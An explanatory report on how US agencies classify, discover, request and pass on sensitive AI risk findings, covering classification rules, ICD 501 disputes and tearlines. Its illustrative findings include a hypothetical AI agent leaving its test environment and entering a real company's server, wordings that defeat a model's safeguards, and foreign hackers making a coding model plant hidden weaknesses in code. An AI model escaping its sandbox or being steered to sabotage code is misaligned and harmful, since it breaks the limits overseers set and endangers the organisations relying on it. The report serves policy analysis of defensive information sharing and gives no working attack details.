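# Sharing sensitive AI risk findings among government agencies without broad public release

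## What are AI risk findings, and why might a government keep them secret?

An AI risk finding is a test result, a discovered flaw or an incident report showing that an AI system could cause serious harm. Findings come from the companies that build AI models, government testers and independent researchers. In the United States, the officials who could act on a finding often work in a different department from the people who made it. Publishing the finding is the simplest way to reach those officials, but it also informs anyone who wants to cause the harm. That risk is why there is interest in sharing findings among agencies while keeping some or all of the content from the public. US agencies already share secrets this way under detailed rules, which officials wrote mostly for intelligence reports rather than laboratory tests of software.

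### The parts of a finding

One example of a model that can help with a dangerous task comes from virology. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes results on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can troubleshoot advanced laboratory work with viruses. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, outscored 43 percent of experts. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent, although most virologists in a survey had not expected a model to outperform a top team until after 2030.

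Anyone can read those scores, and a malicious reader gains little from them. The transcripts behind a score would help that reader more, because a correct answer to a laboratory problem is also laboratory instruction. So it helps to divide a finding into its conclusion (what the system can do, or did), the evidence for it, the method used to get the result, and the remedy.

Some findings concern flaws in a model's safeguards. If a tester discovers a wording that gets a model to answer questions its developer trained it to refuse, the wording is nearly the whole finding, since anyone who has it can paste it in. A similar case from October 2025 involved a safeguard outside any model. Egan and colleagues recount that Microsoft researchers used openly available AI tools to redesign toxic proteins such as ricin so that the variants got past the screening software of companies that make DNA to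 order. Microsoft worked with industry and government on patches, and some of the fixes were still incomplete on 1 November 2025. The public could safely learn that the screening had a flaw, but publishing the list of variants that got through would be riskier.

An incident might involve an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks with software tools) leaving its test environment and entering a real company's server. Other organisations running the same agent need to know within hours that this happened, but they have much less need to know the company's name.

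| Finding | Conclusion | Evidence | Method | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with work on viruses | Low danger: a score | High: transcripts contain the help itself | High: prompts that drew out the help; published questions also spoil the test | Low, unless it shows which requests still get through |
| A wording defeats a model's safeguards | Low to moderate: attackers learn that a hole exists | High: examples of successful attacks | Very high: the wording is the attack | Low once in place; earlier, it can point to the hole |
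| An agent enters a company's server | Low, and urgent for others | Moderate: logs may expose the victim's network | High while the hole stays open | Low for those who have applied it |

These ratings are rough, and the low ones for conclusions have exceptions. If a developer has released a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it, and an attacker can learn which model to download from a public statement that it excels at some dangerous task. A conclusion can also reveal the method behind it. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, provides for a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the arrangement but acknowledges that secrecy keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Adversaries might still work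 this out if enough scores were published.

### Who makes findings and who needs them

Developers test their own models before release and watch for misuse afterwards. In July 2025 OpenAI judged its ChatGPT Agent system to have high-risk biological and chemical capabilities, and that same year Anthropic reported that people with few technical skills were using AI models in sophisticated cyberattacks. Outside evaluators also look for risks. Palisade Research, for example, has used existing systems to demonstrate increasingly autonomous hacking. Within government, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, tests models. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, has worked with Anthropic since early 2024 to assess whether the company's models pose nuclear risks.

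Which agencies need a finding depends on the risk it describes. A flaw in widely used software concerns the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. Evidence that an AI model can help with pathogens concerns the health department, and evidence that it can help with nuclear weapons concerns the Energy Department. Defence and intelligence agencies need findings to protect their own systems and to watch foreign users of AI.

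According to Egan and colleagues, a few companies have the deepest understanding of how models work, while the government has expertise on nuclear, biological and cyber threats that those companies lack. A developer can record that its model answered a question about weapons design, but may be unable to tell whether the answer was correct or revealed anything not already in a textbook. Some findings therefore can't be fully assessed until a second organisation reviews them.

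### What classification is

Classification is an authorised US official's formal decision that disclosing information would harm national security. Presidents, rather than Congress, have made nearly all the rules for it, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (September 2026). The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which falls under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954.

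The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the general framework for classifying information. Its three levels differ by the harm an official could reasonably expect from disclosure: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify, the official must leave the information unclassified, and if the doubt is about the level, the official must choose the lower one.

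The information must also fall under at least one of eight headings:

- military plans, weapons systems or operations;
- information from foreign governments;
- intelligence activities, sources and methods, or cryptology;
- foreign relations;
- scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security;
- programmes for safeguarding nuclear materials or facilities;
- vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, installations or infrastructure relating to national security;
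- the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction.

AI risk findings easily fit several of these categories. The virology transcripts could come under the last, and a way to bypass a model's safeguards, or the agent's route into the server, could come under the category on vulnerabilities. But the order defines national security as national defence and foreign relations, so officials would have no obvious grounds for classifying evidence that a chatbot encourages self-harm among teenagers, even though this would be an AI risk finding by any ordinary standard.

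The order also limits classification to information that the government owns, controls or produced, or that someone produced for it. The results of a test that a company runs for its own purposes and keeps in its own files do not qualify. If the company gives an agency a copy, the agency may be able to classify that copy, but the order does not obviously give it authority over the original. Nuclear weapons design is again an exception, because the US government has long treated such information as secret from the moment anyone creates it.

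Officials may not classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to spare a person or organisation embarrassment, or to restrain competition. When they do classify something, they must set a date or event for its release. The default is ten years and the usual maximum is 25, which is a very long time in the life of an AI model. An official could instead arrange for a report on a flaw to be released once the flaw is fixed.

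The Obama administration also required agencies to mark which portions of a document are classified and, when feasible, to put a small classified portion in a separate addendum. This helps when some parts of a finding are more dangerous than others. For example, a report's conclusion can be unclassified while its method is Secret. But officials may also classify a compilation of harmless items if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone. Fifty test scores that are harmless individually might together show where the government's testing is weak.

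### Who may classify

Only certain people can make an original classification decision, the first decision that a piece of information needs protection. President Obama's designations, published in the Federal Register as *Original Classification Authority* (2010), gave the secretaries of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, among others, authority up to Top Secret. The secretaries of Commerce and of Health and Human Services received authority only up to Secret, which they may delegate to subordinates. Under those designations, no one at Commerce, CAISI's parent department, could mark a wholly new finding Top Secret.

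If an employee or contractor without classification authority produces something that seems to need classification, they must protect it and promptly send it to an agency that has an interest in the subject and the authority to classify it. That agency has 30 days to decide, which is slow for a flaw that attackers may already be using.

Most markings come from derivative classification, in which anyone who summarises or extracts classified material must carry its markings into the new document. This requires no special authority. For example, if a test's scoring threshold is classified, every later report that reveals it must carry the same marking. The Knight First Amendment Institute cites 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, the last year with government-wide figures.

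Classification mistakes spread the same way. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that, in a memo of 5 October 2026, the Pentagon's deputy head blamed outdated procedures for incorrect classifications that keep parts of the defence department from sharing data with each other.

### Clearance, need to know and compartments

A marking indicates how much harm disclosure might do. To read the document, a person must meet three conditions in the Obama administration's order. An agency must have found the person eligible, which is what people usually mean by a clearance. The person must have signed a nondisclosure agreement. The person must also have a need to know, meaning that someone in the executive branch has determined that he or she requires that specific information for an authorised government task. A Top Secret clearance therefore doesn't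 entitle someone to read every Top Secret file; for example, it doesn't entitle a specialist in ship engines to read a report on how a model helps with nerve agents.

Under the need-to-know test, the holder of a report must judge whether someone else needs it for their work. This can be hard with AI findings because the holder may not realise who is exposed. For example, a tester who finds a flaw in a coding model may not know that an energy laboratory uses the model.

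A special access program restricts a defined class of secrets more tightly than their classification level alone would. Normally, only the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), the Attorney General, the secretaries of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and State, or their principal deputies can create one. They must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that ordinary access rules will not protect it. Intelligence agencies also divide secrets about their sources and methods into compartments, each with its own list of approved readers. An AI finding that relied on an intercepted foreign message could be placed in a compartment, even if the flaw it described were ordinary.

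These conditions exclude many people with practical reasons to read a finding. Hickok expects that many cybersecurity professionals at companies running critical infrastructure will never learn the results of the classified benchmark, and that even a model's own developers may not if they lack clearances. In an emergency, the order allows an agency head to disclose classified information to otherwise ineligible people to meet an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The agency head must disclose as little as possible, to as few people as possible.

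Information that does not meet the test for classification can still be "controlled unclassified information" if a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect it. Readers need a lawful government purpose but usually no clearance. The category can include a company's confidential data or details of a weakness in a civilian network, so agencies could use it to share many AI findings with staff who are not cleared to read Secret files.

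### Three different reasons for withholding

An agency may decline to publish a test report to protect national security, a company's trade secrets or the privacy of unfinished internal discussions. People easily confuse these reasons because the public doesn't see the report in any of the three cases. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, has a separate exemption for each.

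One report can contain all three. Suppose government testers examine an unreleased model. Their report includes prompts that get the model to help with a toxin, a description of how the developer trained the model, and an early draft in which two testers disagree about how alarming the results are. The prompts may justify classification. The training details are the developer's property, and the developer may stop handing over models if officials let them reach its competitors. The draft may deserve protection, but only so that the testers can argue candidly before their agency takes a position, and that protection does not generally cover the facts in it.

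The reason for keeping a finding secret determines who else in government can read it. If it is classified, only cleared people with a need to know can read it. If it contains trade secrets, sharing depends on the law and on what the agency promised the company, and their agreement can allow sharing with other agencies from the start. If it is still a draft, it can go to any colleague whose comments the authors want. An official who marks a whole report Secret to protect the company's training methods, or to put off an awkward argument, misuses the classification system and shuts out uncleared engineers who could have fixed something.

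### Which agencies belong to the intelligence community

Executive Order 13526 applies to every executive agency that holds classified information. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who heads the intelligence community, issues the more detailed rules on how agencies find, request and pass on one another's secret reports, but these rules bind only the community's members. *Members of the IC*, published by the DNI's office, lists 18 members. Two are independent, the DNI's office and the Central Intelligence Agency. Nine belong to the defence department, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems. The other seven are parts of other departments, and include the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the intelligence offices of Energy, Homeland Security, State and Treasury.

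Apart from the NSA, most of the bodies that handle AI findings are not on the list. CAISI is not on it, and neither is any part of the Commerce or health departments. The list includes two parts of Homeland Security, the Office of Intelligence and Analysis and Coast Guard Intelligence, but not CISA. Energy's intelligence office is a member, but the National Nuclear Security Administration, which tests models for nuclear risk, is not. Hickok names the NSA, CISA and the Treasury as the agencies that build Executive Order 14409's classified benchmark. Of these, the NSA is on the list, CISA is not, and the Treasury is represented only by its intelligence office.

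The President can add parts of any department to the intelligence community without a new law, and so can the DNI and the head of that department acting together (U.S. Code, 2023). The DNI and the Commerce Secretary could therefore, in principle, add CAISI. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the current DNI, Jay Clayton, had also taken charge of the White House's AI portfolio. The appointment gives him a say in AI policy well beyond the intelligence agencies, but it does not put CAISI, CISA or the health department under his intelligence directives.

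## How does one intelligence agency find and request another's secret report?

Analysts in the US intelligence community can search electronically for one another's secret reports and request any that seem relevant to their work. An agency that refuses must give its reasons in writing, and a panel acting for the analyst can appeal the refusal as far as the Director of National Intelligence (DNI). Most of these rules come from Intelligence Community Directive 501 (ICD 501), *Discovery and Dissemination or Retrieval of Information within the Intelligence Community*, which the Office of the DNI (ODNI) issued in 2009.

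The directive took effect on 21 January 2009, as part of the reforms that followed intelligence failures before the September 11 attacks. It treats intelligence as a national asset. The agency that collects information looks after it for the whole community and has a "responsibility to provide" it. That means making the information findable by computer, letting colleagues open as much of it as possible without asking, and presuming that those who do ask have a need to know.

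Readers must also look for information that could help with their assigned work (the "responsibility to discover") and ask for anything relevant that they find but cannot open (the "responsibility to request"). An analyst who searches only her own agency's files is neglecting the first duty. ODNI also told its personnel chief to make information-sharing training mandatory and link it to staff appraisals.

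ICD 501 appears to be still in force and unamended. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* listed it in July 2026, and ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Guidance* listed the more detailed guidance that goes with it. Both lists are on an archived website that ODNI no longer updates, so they are weaker evidence than current lists would be. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*, an independent index, records the withdrawal of two other directives in January 2025 and shows no change to ICD 501. The rules may still change, since a notice on both ODNI lists describes the community's policies as under review for compliance with "Executive direction".

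### What the directive covers

ICD 501 applies to information an agency has collected and analysis it has produced. Collected information is covered as soon as the agency obtains it, even if no one has processed it. Analysis is covered once someone in the agency has reviewed or validated it, even if the agency has never shared it outside. The directive excludes records of internal administration, such as budgets and personnel files, and information that concerns only law enforcement. An FBI file on a fraudster who used a chatbot to write scam emails would probably fall outside the directive, though any intelligence in the file would be covered.

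The information must also be "intelligence" or "intelligence-related". ODNI's definition of "intelligence" includes foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, but the directive does not define "intelligence-related". A report that foreign hackers are misusing an AI model clearly qualifies, but it is unclear from the text whether a report on a laboratory test does. If NSA staff measured how well an American company's unreleased model could hack, an NSA lawyer could argue that the directive did not apply to their report because it described a domestic product rather than the activities of a foreign power. An analyst at another agency could reply that a test by an intelligence agency for a national security purpose is "intelligence-related" on any natural reading.

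### Finding the report

In a hypothetical case, an analyst in the Energy Department's intelligence office is responsible for warning the department's nuclear laboratories about foreign hackers. The laboratories use a commercial AI model to write and maintain the software that runs their equipment. The NSA has intercepted messages in which a foreign hacking group explains how to make this model insert hidden weaknesses into the code it writes. An NSA report contains the agency's conclusion, the messages, the hackers' wording and a pattern that would let a customer find the damaged code.

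The agency that wrote the report does not know that the laboratories use the model, so it has not sent the report to the Energy Department. On Monday 1 March 2027 the analyst searches for the model's name. She finds an entry for the report but cannot open the report itself.

Under the directive, she has "discovered" the report, which ODNI defines as learning that information exists without necessarily learning its content. She could get the content through dissemination, where the agency that holds the report sends it to her, or through retrieval, where she opens it herself on a computer system. Discovery is not a request, so the NSA doesn't have to do anything just because she has seen the entry.

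Because finding a report and requesting it are separate steps, agencies can show an entry to many more people than they would trust with the report. This also helps when the agency holding a report does not realise who else needs it. The NSA had no reason to think the Energy Department needed its report, but the department's analyst knows what software her laboratories run.

A senior official called a steward decides how much an analyst can see. The head of each agency must appoint at least one steward for every type of collection the agency carries out, and at least one for its analysis. Stewards can approve some reports in advance for automatic retrieval, which lets an authorised analyst who finds the entry open the file. For more sensitive reports, they can limit the entry to metadata, a short description of the report.

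According to ODNI, a limited entry must still have enough detail for an authorised reader to judge reasonably whether the report is relevant, and must include instructions for requesting the content. "Foreign hackers manipulating a commercial coding model to weaken industrial software", followed by the model's name, would meet that standard. "Foreign cyber activity, February 2027" hardly would, because it could describe thousands of reports. The more specific description also reveals the report's conclusion, but that is usually the safest part of an AI finding for officials to reveal. Where even the conclusion is dangerous to reveal, the steward has to choose between a vague entry that the right people overlook and a clear one that tells every searcher something sensitive.

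Agencies had until 1 June 2009, a little over four months, to make their previously circulated finished analysis discoverable. Databases were to follow in stages, and ODNI asked agencies to include older information only as far as practicable. New computer systems had to support searching and retrieval from the start. An agency that could not comply had to tell the DNI in writing why it couldn't and how it would catch up, and the directive contains no other penalty.

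### Who may search

Only "authorised IC [intelligence community] personnel" may search across agencies. They must be US persons, a legal category that includes citizens and permanent residents, with a suitable clearance and an assigned task that requires information. They must work for an intelligence agency, be on assignment to one or act on its behalf, and the head of that agency must name them. Contractors can qualify.

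A tester at CAISI does not qualify through that job because CAISI is outside the intelligence community. But the definition covers people on assignment, so the same tester could search for reports while posted to the NSA or the Energy Department's intelligence office if she met the other conditions. Such postings would require no change to the directive, but they would give access only to the few people on assignment, not to CAISI itself.

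At first each agency head supplied a list of authorised names. ODNI intended the lists as a stopgap until computer systems could decide access from a user's attributes, which are recorded facts such as employer, clearance and current assignment. In *Attribute-Based Authorization and Access Management* (2010), ODNI told agencies to use attributes to control access by software processes as well as by people. An attribute system can open a report to every cleared analyst who works on threats to energy, including new analysts whose names the steward has never seen.

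Wider access also gives a disloyal employee more to steal, so ODNI linked access to auditing. The community's chief information officer had to set procedures for reviewing records of users' activity on these systems, both to catch spies and to support oversight. The number of people whom stewards approve to retrieve reports may depend on how many the agencies can adequately audit. The directive sets no such limit on how many people may search the reports' descriptions.

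### When a steward may refuse

The energy analyst now sends the NSA steward a written request that must describe her role and the assigned task that creates her need. She sends copies to two Sensitive Review Boards, one acting for her agency and one for the NSA. Each board is a small panel of senior officials cleared to see nearly everything. The boards take over the request if the steward refuses it. ODNI's *Sensitive Review Board and Information Sharing Dispute Resolution Process* (2009), or ICPG 501.2, governs their work. An Intelligence Community Policy Guidance (ICPG) contains detailed rules under a directive.

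The steward must accept the analyst's statement as proof that she has a need to know, unless he has specific information to the contrary, such as staff records showing that she moved to the Energy Department's budget office the month before. A general feeling that the Energy Department should not have intercepted messages is not enough.

Once the steward accepts that the requester needs the report, he can refuse to share it on two grounds. The first is that a law or court order forbids sharing it. ICPG 501.2 also lets him refuse if sharing would violate guidelines approved by the Attorney General, which mostly protect information about Americans. The second is risk, for which ODNI requires him to set out "specific, articulable facts" showing that the risk of sharing the report with the requester significantly outweighs her need for it.

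Withholding the report is justified only if the risk "significantly" outweighs the need, so she should get it if the two are about equal or the risk is only slightly greater. ODNI gives no scale for measuring either one, so two careful stewards could reach different answers from the same facts, but the text favors sharing when the balance is close.

The steward must weigh the risks of sharing against the risks of refusing, and ODNI lists the main ones. Sharing may expose sources, methods and activities, or lead to a deliberate or accidental leak. Refusing may harm another agency's work, or leave its analysts to give policymakers incomplete or mistaken judgments. A steward acting on instinct would probably give too much weight to the risks of sharing, because his own agency loses the source if something leaks, while another agency bears the harm from a refusal. He may also be unable to estimate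 that harm without help, so the requesting analyst has good reason to describe her need in detail.

Suppose the NSA steward refuses the request and writes only that the report is highly sensitive. That is true of nearly every Top Secret report and has no bearing on whether this analyst should read it. The steward could make a stronger case by explaining that only six people use the channel on which the NSA intercepted the messages, and that the hackers abandoned an earlier channel two weeks after a newspaper described it. The steward might add that the analyst plans to pass what she learns to laboratory engineers, most of whom have no clearance. This is especially relevant because ICPG 501.2 refers to the risk of providing the information "to the requestor", not to the report's general sensitivity.

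Even this refusal may be too broad. The facts are good reasons to withhold the messages but weaker reasons to withhold the pattern that identifies damaged code. Engineers could search for the pattern without learning how the NSA discovered it, although the hackers might guess how if the laboratories suddenly cleaned up their software. The steward could release part of the report and withhold the rest. Under the rules this is a partial denial, which he must justify in the same way as a full one.

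An agency may also set special security or training conditions for its most sensitive material, but these cannot be stricter than the conditions for its own authorised staff. For example, the NSA could require the energy analyst to take a course on handling intercepts only if its own readers have to take the same course.

### From refusal to the DNI

A steward who refuses a request has ten business days from receiving it to send the refusal in writing to both boards. ODNI's directive says the requester should receive the justification too, but under ICPG 501.2 she hears from her own board, which passes on the reasons only "as appropriate". An analyst might therefore learn that the NSA has turned her down without learning why, perhaps because the reasons would reveal the source.

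Her board has five business days to consult her and must decide whether to contest the refusal. If the board thinks her case is weak, she cannot continue the dispute alone. If the board contests the refusal, the two boards have seven business days to review it together and look for a settlement. ODNI encourages them to consider partial or edited versions when they cannot agree on full access. Here, Energy's side could propose a version that removes the messages but keeps the pattern. The next part covers such edited versions, called tearlines, and markings that let an author agency control where a report goes next.

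If the boards cannot agree, they have three business days to refer the dispute to the DNI. The file goes first to the Senior Review Group, a body in the DNI's office under the official responsible for information sharing. The file must contain the justification for the request, the facts behind the refusal, the reasons for the dispute and the content of the disputed report. The group has 15 business days to make sure the file is complete and forward it to the DNI, who then issues a written decision.

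| Step | Who acts | Business days allowed | Running total | Latest date in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written refusal | NSA steward | 10 | 10 | 15 March |
| Consultation with the analyst | Board acting for Energy | 5 | 15 | 22 March |
| Attempt to settle | Both boards | 7 | 22 | 31 March |
| Referral to the DNI | Both boards | 3 | 25 | 5 April |
| Checking and forwarding the file | Senior Review Group | 15 | 40 | 26 April |
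| Written decision | DNI | No deadline | | |

The deadlines add up to 40 business days, or eight weeks if there are no public holidays. The officials could finish sooner, but they could also take longer without breaking the rules. The five-day limit clearly covers the board's consultation with the analyst, but it may not cover the board's decision to contest the refusal, and the DNI has no deadline for deciding.

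An eight-week wait might do little harm if the report concerned a foreign navy's long-term plans. In the invented case, the laboratories would keep using the model, and each day's work could add more damaged code. The analyst would know from the catalogue entry that something was wrong, and she could probably advise engineers with the right clearance to be careful. Without the pattern, they would not know which code to remove.

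ODNI notes that the dispute procedure is additional to other ways of seeking information, so in the meantime she could call a contact at the NSA or ask her superiors to raise the matter with their counterparts there. Her board can also withdraw the dispute at any time, for instance after an informal deal.

The directive provides for six boards, one each at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the DNI's office. The Defense Intelligence Agency's board includes members from the armed services. Energy's intelligence office has no board and relies on the one in the DNI's office, which also acts for those of the State, Treasury and Homeland Security departments, among others.

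This arrangement helps a small office because the board in the DNI's office probably has more influence with the NSA than a panel of Energy officials would, and it is close to the person who makes the final decision. But the board has to represent many agencies, and a member from the State Department may know very little about laboratory software. To limit this problem, ODNI requires board members to understand, individually or as a group, their own agencies' work and something of the others'. They must also hold at least grade 15, the top grade of the main civil service pay scale.

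The boards must record every request and its outcome. When the Senior Review Group asks, they must also supply quarterly reports with the number of requests and disputes, how long each took and how it ended. These figures would show whether stewards apply the presumption in favour of sharing. A low number of disputes would be hard to interpret on its own, since it could mean that stewards rarely refuse requests or that analysts have stopped making them.

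### Urgent requests and legal obstacles

The analyst or her board can ask for expedited review in urgent circumstances. ODNI's examples include the need to prevent death or serious injury, significant threats to national security, and policy decisions that cannot wait. The hidden weaknesses in laboratory software would seem to qualify as a national security threat, and perhaps as a threat to life if the equipment handled dangerous material.

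In an expedited case, the boards or the DNI must make "every effort" to resolve the dispute as soon as possible. This could shorten the process from weeks to days if the officials cooperate, but the guidance sets no specific deadline. Expedited review also applies only to the dispute, which does not begin until the steward refuses the request. Read literally, the rule still gives the steward ten business days to answer the original request, although a sensible steward would answer sooner. An AI agent that has begun entering companies' servers could do much of its damage in that time.

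Legal objections take longer to resolve than objections about risk. If the dispute concerns a statute, a court order or guidelines that the Attorney General has approved, the boards must consult their agencies' lawyers and get ten more business days to do so. This raises the total from 40 business days to 50, or ten weeks. If the DNI and the agency heads still cannot resolve the dispute after consulting their lawyers, the DNI must refer it to the Attorney General, who has no deadline either.

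The guidance gives the example of information about US persons that the government collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the law on electronic surveillance for intelligence purposes. AI reports could run into these restrictions quite often, because US intelligence rules generally count American companies as US persons, along with citizens and permanent residents, and many of the leading AI developers are American. In the invented case, the hackers' messages might name the model's developer or an employee they hoped to bribe. The NSA might have to remove those names, or show that the energy analyst needed them, before sharing the messages. The pattern in the damaged code would not raise this problem unless it identified someone.

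### What the analyst may do with the report

If the DNI decides for the analyst, ODNI's *Subsequent Use of Information* (ICPG 501.3, 2010) allows her to use the report only in line with the mission need that justified her access. She must also follow the report's classification markings and any agreement between the NSA and Energy's intelligence office about handling and disclosure. The decision therefore does not entitle her to forward the report to laboratory engineers, even though she requested it out of concern for their safety.

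She is responsible for finding out, as best she can, how good and reliable the information is. ODNI encourages her to contact the steward, who must help her fully. In the NSA case, she should ask whether anyone has tested the pattern on real code or whether the NSA knows of it only from the hackers' boasts. Her office bears the risk if it relies on the report and the report turns out to be wrong.

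An Energy Department analyst who uses an NSA report in her own warning must cite it in enough detail for readers to identify it. Otherwise, later analysts might mistake her warning for independent confirmation of the NSA's, when both rest on the same source.

### Reports that do not appear in a search

The analyst in this example might have found no entry, because sometimes even the existence of a report is secret. If a report described a small hacking group's private plans, for instance, anyone who found its entry would learn that an American agency had a way to listen to the group.

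ODNI allows the head of an agency to keep information out of searches if he or she determines that discovery, or confirmation that the information exists, will do one of the following:

- jeopardise the protection of sources, methods or activities;
- compromise a criminal or national security investigation;
- conflict with the law, or with rules that protect privacy and civil liberties.

The agency head can hide the report immediately, and the exemption lasts until the DNI decides on it under ICPG 501.1, the guidance on exemptions from discovery. ICD 501 sets no deadline for that decision.

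The grounds for hiding an entry concern how an agency obtained the information, what it is doing with it and what the law forbids. None specifically concerns information that would be dangerous in anyone's hands, such as a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards. If a government tester found such a prompt through routine work, an entry stating that the finding exists might expose no source, investigation or private person. The agency would then have to list the report and protect the prompt by withholding the content. It could try to hide the entry by arguing that it would reveal a testing method, which would be plausible for some tests but much less plausible for a prompt copied from a public internet forum.

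Hidden reports remain open to the Sensitive Review Boards unless the DNI decides otherwise. Board members may ask a steward to share a hidden report with a particular person in their agency, and if the steward refuses, they can use the same dispute procedure. ODNI makes board members responsible for ensuring that the right people get the information they need, even when it is hidden.

| Status of the report | What an authorised analyst sees | What board members can do |
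|---|---|---|
| Open for automatic retrieval | Description and full text | Nothing further is necessary |
| Description only | Description and instructions for asking | Contest a refusal |
| Hidden from searches | Nothing | Learn of the report and request it for a named colleague |
| Hidden, with board access restricted | Nothing | Nothing, or only what the DNI's restriction allows |

This safeguard is useful, but it depends on what a few officials happen to remember. If the NSA had hidden its report on the coding model, someone on the board in the DNI's office would need to know both that the report existed and that Energy's laboratories used the model. The search system normally makes such connections by showing report descriptions to the many people who know their own agencies' exposure. A board with a handful of members can't match that, particularly if the relevant fact is which software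 a laboratory 2,000 miles away uses.

Board members may also lack access to some information. Security staff have 15 business days to clear a new member, and the same time to clear existing members for a new programme of specially controlled information after an agency sets it up. An agency head may ask the DNI to deny some or all board members access to particular information, and can include this in a request to hide a report. The agency head must provide a "compelling justification" and consider whether the restriction would prevent the boards from doing their job. The DNI has 15 business days to review the request, and the Senior Review Group must review existing restrictions by 1 July each year.

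### When the DNI is part of the dispute

The DNI is the final judge in this procedure but can also suspend the presumption in favour of sharing. ICD 501 requires stewards to make information discoverable "unless otherwise determined by the DNI". According to CBS News' *Gabbard barred sharing intelligence on Russia-Ukraine negotiations with "Five Eyes" partners*, Tulsi Gabbard, then DNI, signed a memo on 20 July 2025 that barred agencies from passing intelligence on the Russia-Ukraine peace talks to foreign governments. The memo also confined distribution to the agencies that had produced the intelligence. A DNI could restrict reports about a particular AI model in the same way, and an analyst who was refused access would then be appealing to the person who had ordered the restriction.

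The DNI's own staff can also request access. In April 2025 Gabbard set up a task force called the Director's Initiatives Group. According to Japan Today's *Top U.S. spy agencies feud over turf, mission*, ODNI officials told Reuters that the CIA consistently blocked the group's access to intelligence. Two people familiar with the dispute said the CIA's position was that the group had acted recklessly and bypassed the usual procedures for sharing and declassifying intelligence.

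The DNI had the formal authority to settle such a dispute with a written decision. But Gabbard had created the group, so the CIA had little reason to regard her as a neutral judge, and the feud over access and responsibilities lasted more than a year. Agencies can also stop sharing intelligence before anyone files a request. Two former officials said in The Straits Times' *‘Little lily pads’* that the FBI withheld some intelligence from the National Counterterrorism Center, part of the DNI's office, for several weeks in late 2025.

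## How is a warning passed on without its secret details?

An agency can write a second version of a secret report, called a tearline, that gives the warning but leaves out how the government learned of it. The name comes from the idea of tearing the less sensitive part off a page and handing it on. *DNI Directive Promotes Use of “Tearline” Documents* (Aftergood, 2012) notes that a 2004 intelligence reform law had already mentioned tearlines as a way to make information easier to share.

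A tearline that includes the code pattern but omits the intercepted messages might help the Energy Department analyst more than an eight-week dispute over the whole NSA report. The NSA would generally have seven calendar days to answer a request for a tearline, or 24 hours if it were urgent.

### What a tearline keeps and omits

ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination* (ICD 209, September 2012) sets the rules. A tearline must state facts and judgments consistently with the original. If the NSA thinks hackers have probably damaged two companies' products, the tearline cannot call this certain to get attention or a remote possibility to avoid alarm. Most readers of a tearline depend on this rule because they never see the original. If the agency later changes its view of the source's credibility, it must tell them.

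Authors may omit details that identify a source or an operation, as well as counterintelligence, covert action and compartmented information. They may also omit material from sensitive foreign partners, material a foreign government supplied under restrictions, and anything a court order forbids them to share. An agency head can exempt other information only if the DNI agrees beforehand.

Like the grounds for hiding a report from searches, these categories fit AI findings poorly. The NSA could treat an intercepted prompt that defeats a model's safeguards as compartmented information and omit it. But if an NSA employee wrote the same prompt during a routine test, none of the standard categories would clearly cover it. The author could reasonably reply that a tearline only has to give the "substance" of a report and that a description of the prompt is enough for a defender, though ICD 209 doesn't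 settle the point.

### When an agency must supply one

Intelligence reports that contain threat information should generally come with a tearline. Recipients can also request a tearline, or ask for one to include something the first version left out.

The rule is stricter for raw reports of domestic threats. If information that an agency has not yet evaluated identifies a specific American, a target or location in the United States, or a method of attack, the agency must supply an unclassified tearline that labels the source's credibility as "potentially credible" or "undetermined". This would cover a tip that someone was using a chatbot to plan how to poison a town's water. Once analysts have evaluated the tip, the stricter rule no longer applies, and a tearline marked Secret might satisfy the directive.

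A requester must state who will receive the tearline and how they will use it. To get an answer within 24 hours, the requester must also cite an immediate threat to Americans or to the country, including its critical infrastructure. Requesters may draft the wording themselves, which helps when they know the readers better than the author agency does, but that agency must approve it.

If the agency refuses, it must give its reasons within the same deadlines. The requester can appeal to the head of that agency or a senior deputy, and agency heads can take unresolved disputes to the DNI. ICD 209 sets no deadline for appeals. Under ICD 501, an agency can refuse to share a report only if the risk of sharing it significantly outweighs the need. ICD 209 has no equivalent test, so an agency has more freedom to refuse a tearline than to refuse the report itself.

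### Writing reports so that others can share them

It is hard to extract a tearline from a report that mixes the warning and its source in every sentence. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products*, the 2017 version of ICD 208, therefore asks analysts to plan for wider use from the start. It ranks five principles in order of importance:

1. know what readers need and what they are cleared to see;
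2. meet the community's analytic standards, including being open about uncertainty;
3. write so that others can reuse the product;
4. make it easy to find;
5. follow the community's principles on transparency to the public.

Public transparency comes last. Sharing with private companies falls under reuse, and analysts should do it when law and policy authorise it.

When similar information of similar credibility is available at several classification levels, analysts should use the least classified version. If a university had already published the trick the hackers used on the coding model, an NSA analyst could cite the university and keep the intercept out of that part of the report. ICD 208 also applies the consistency rule to confidence levels and statements of probability, so a tearline has to keep the word "likely" if the original depends on it.

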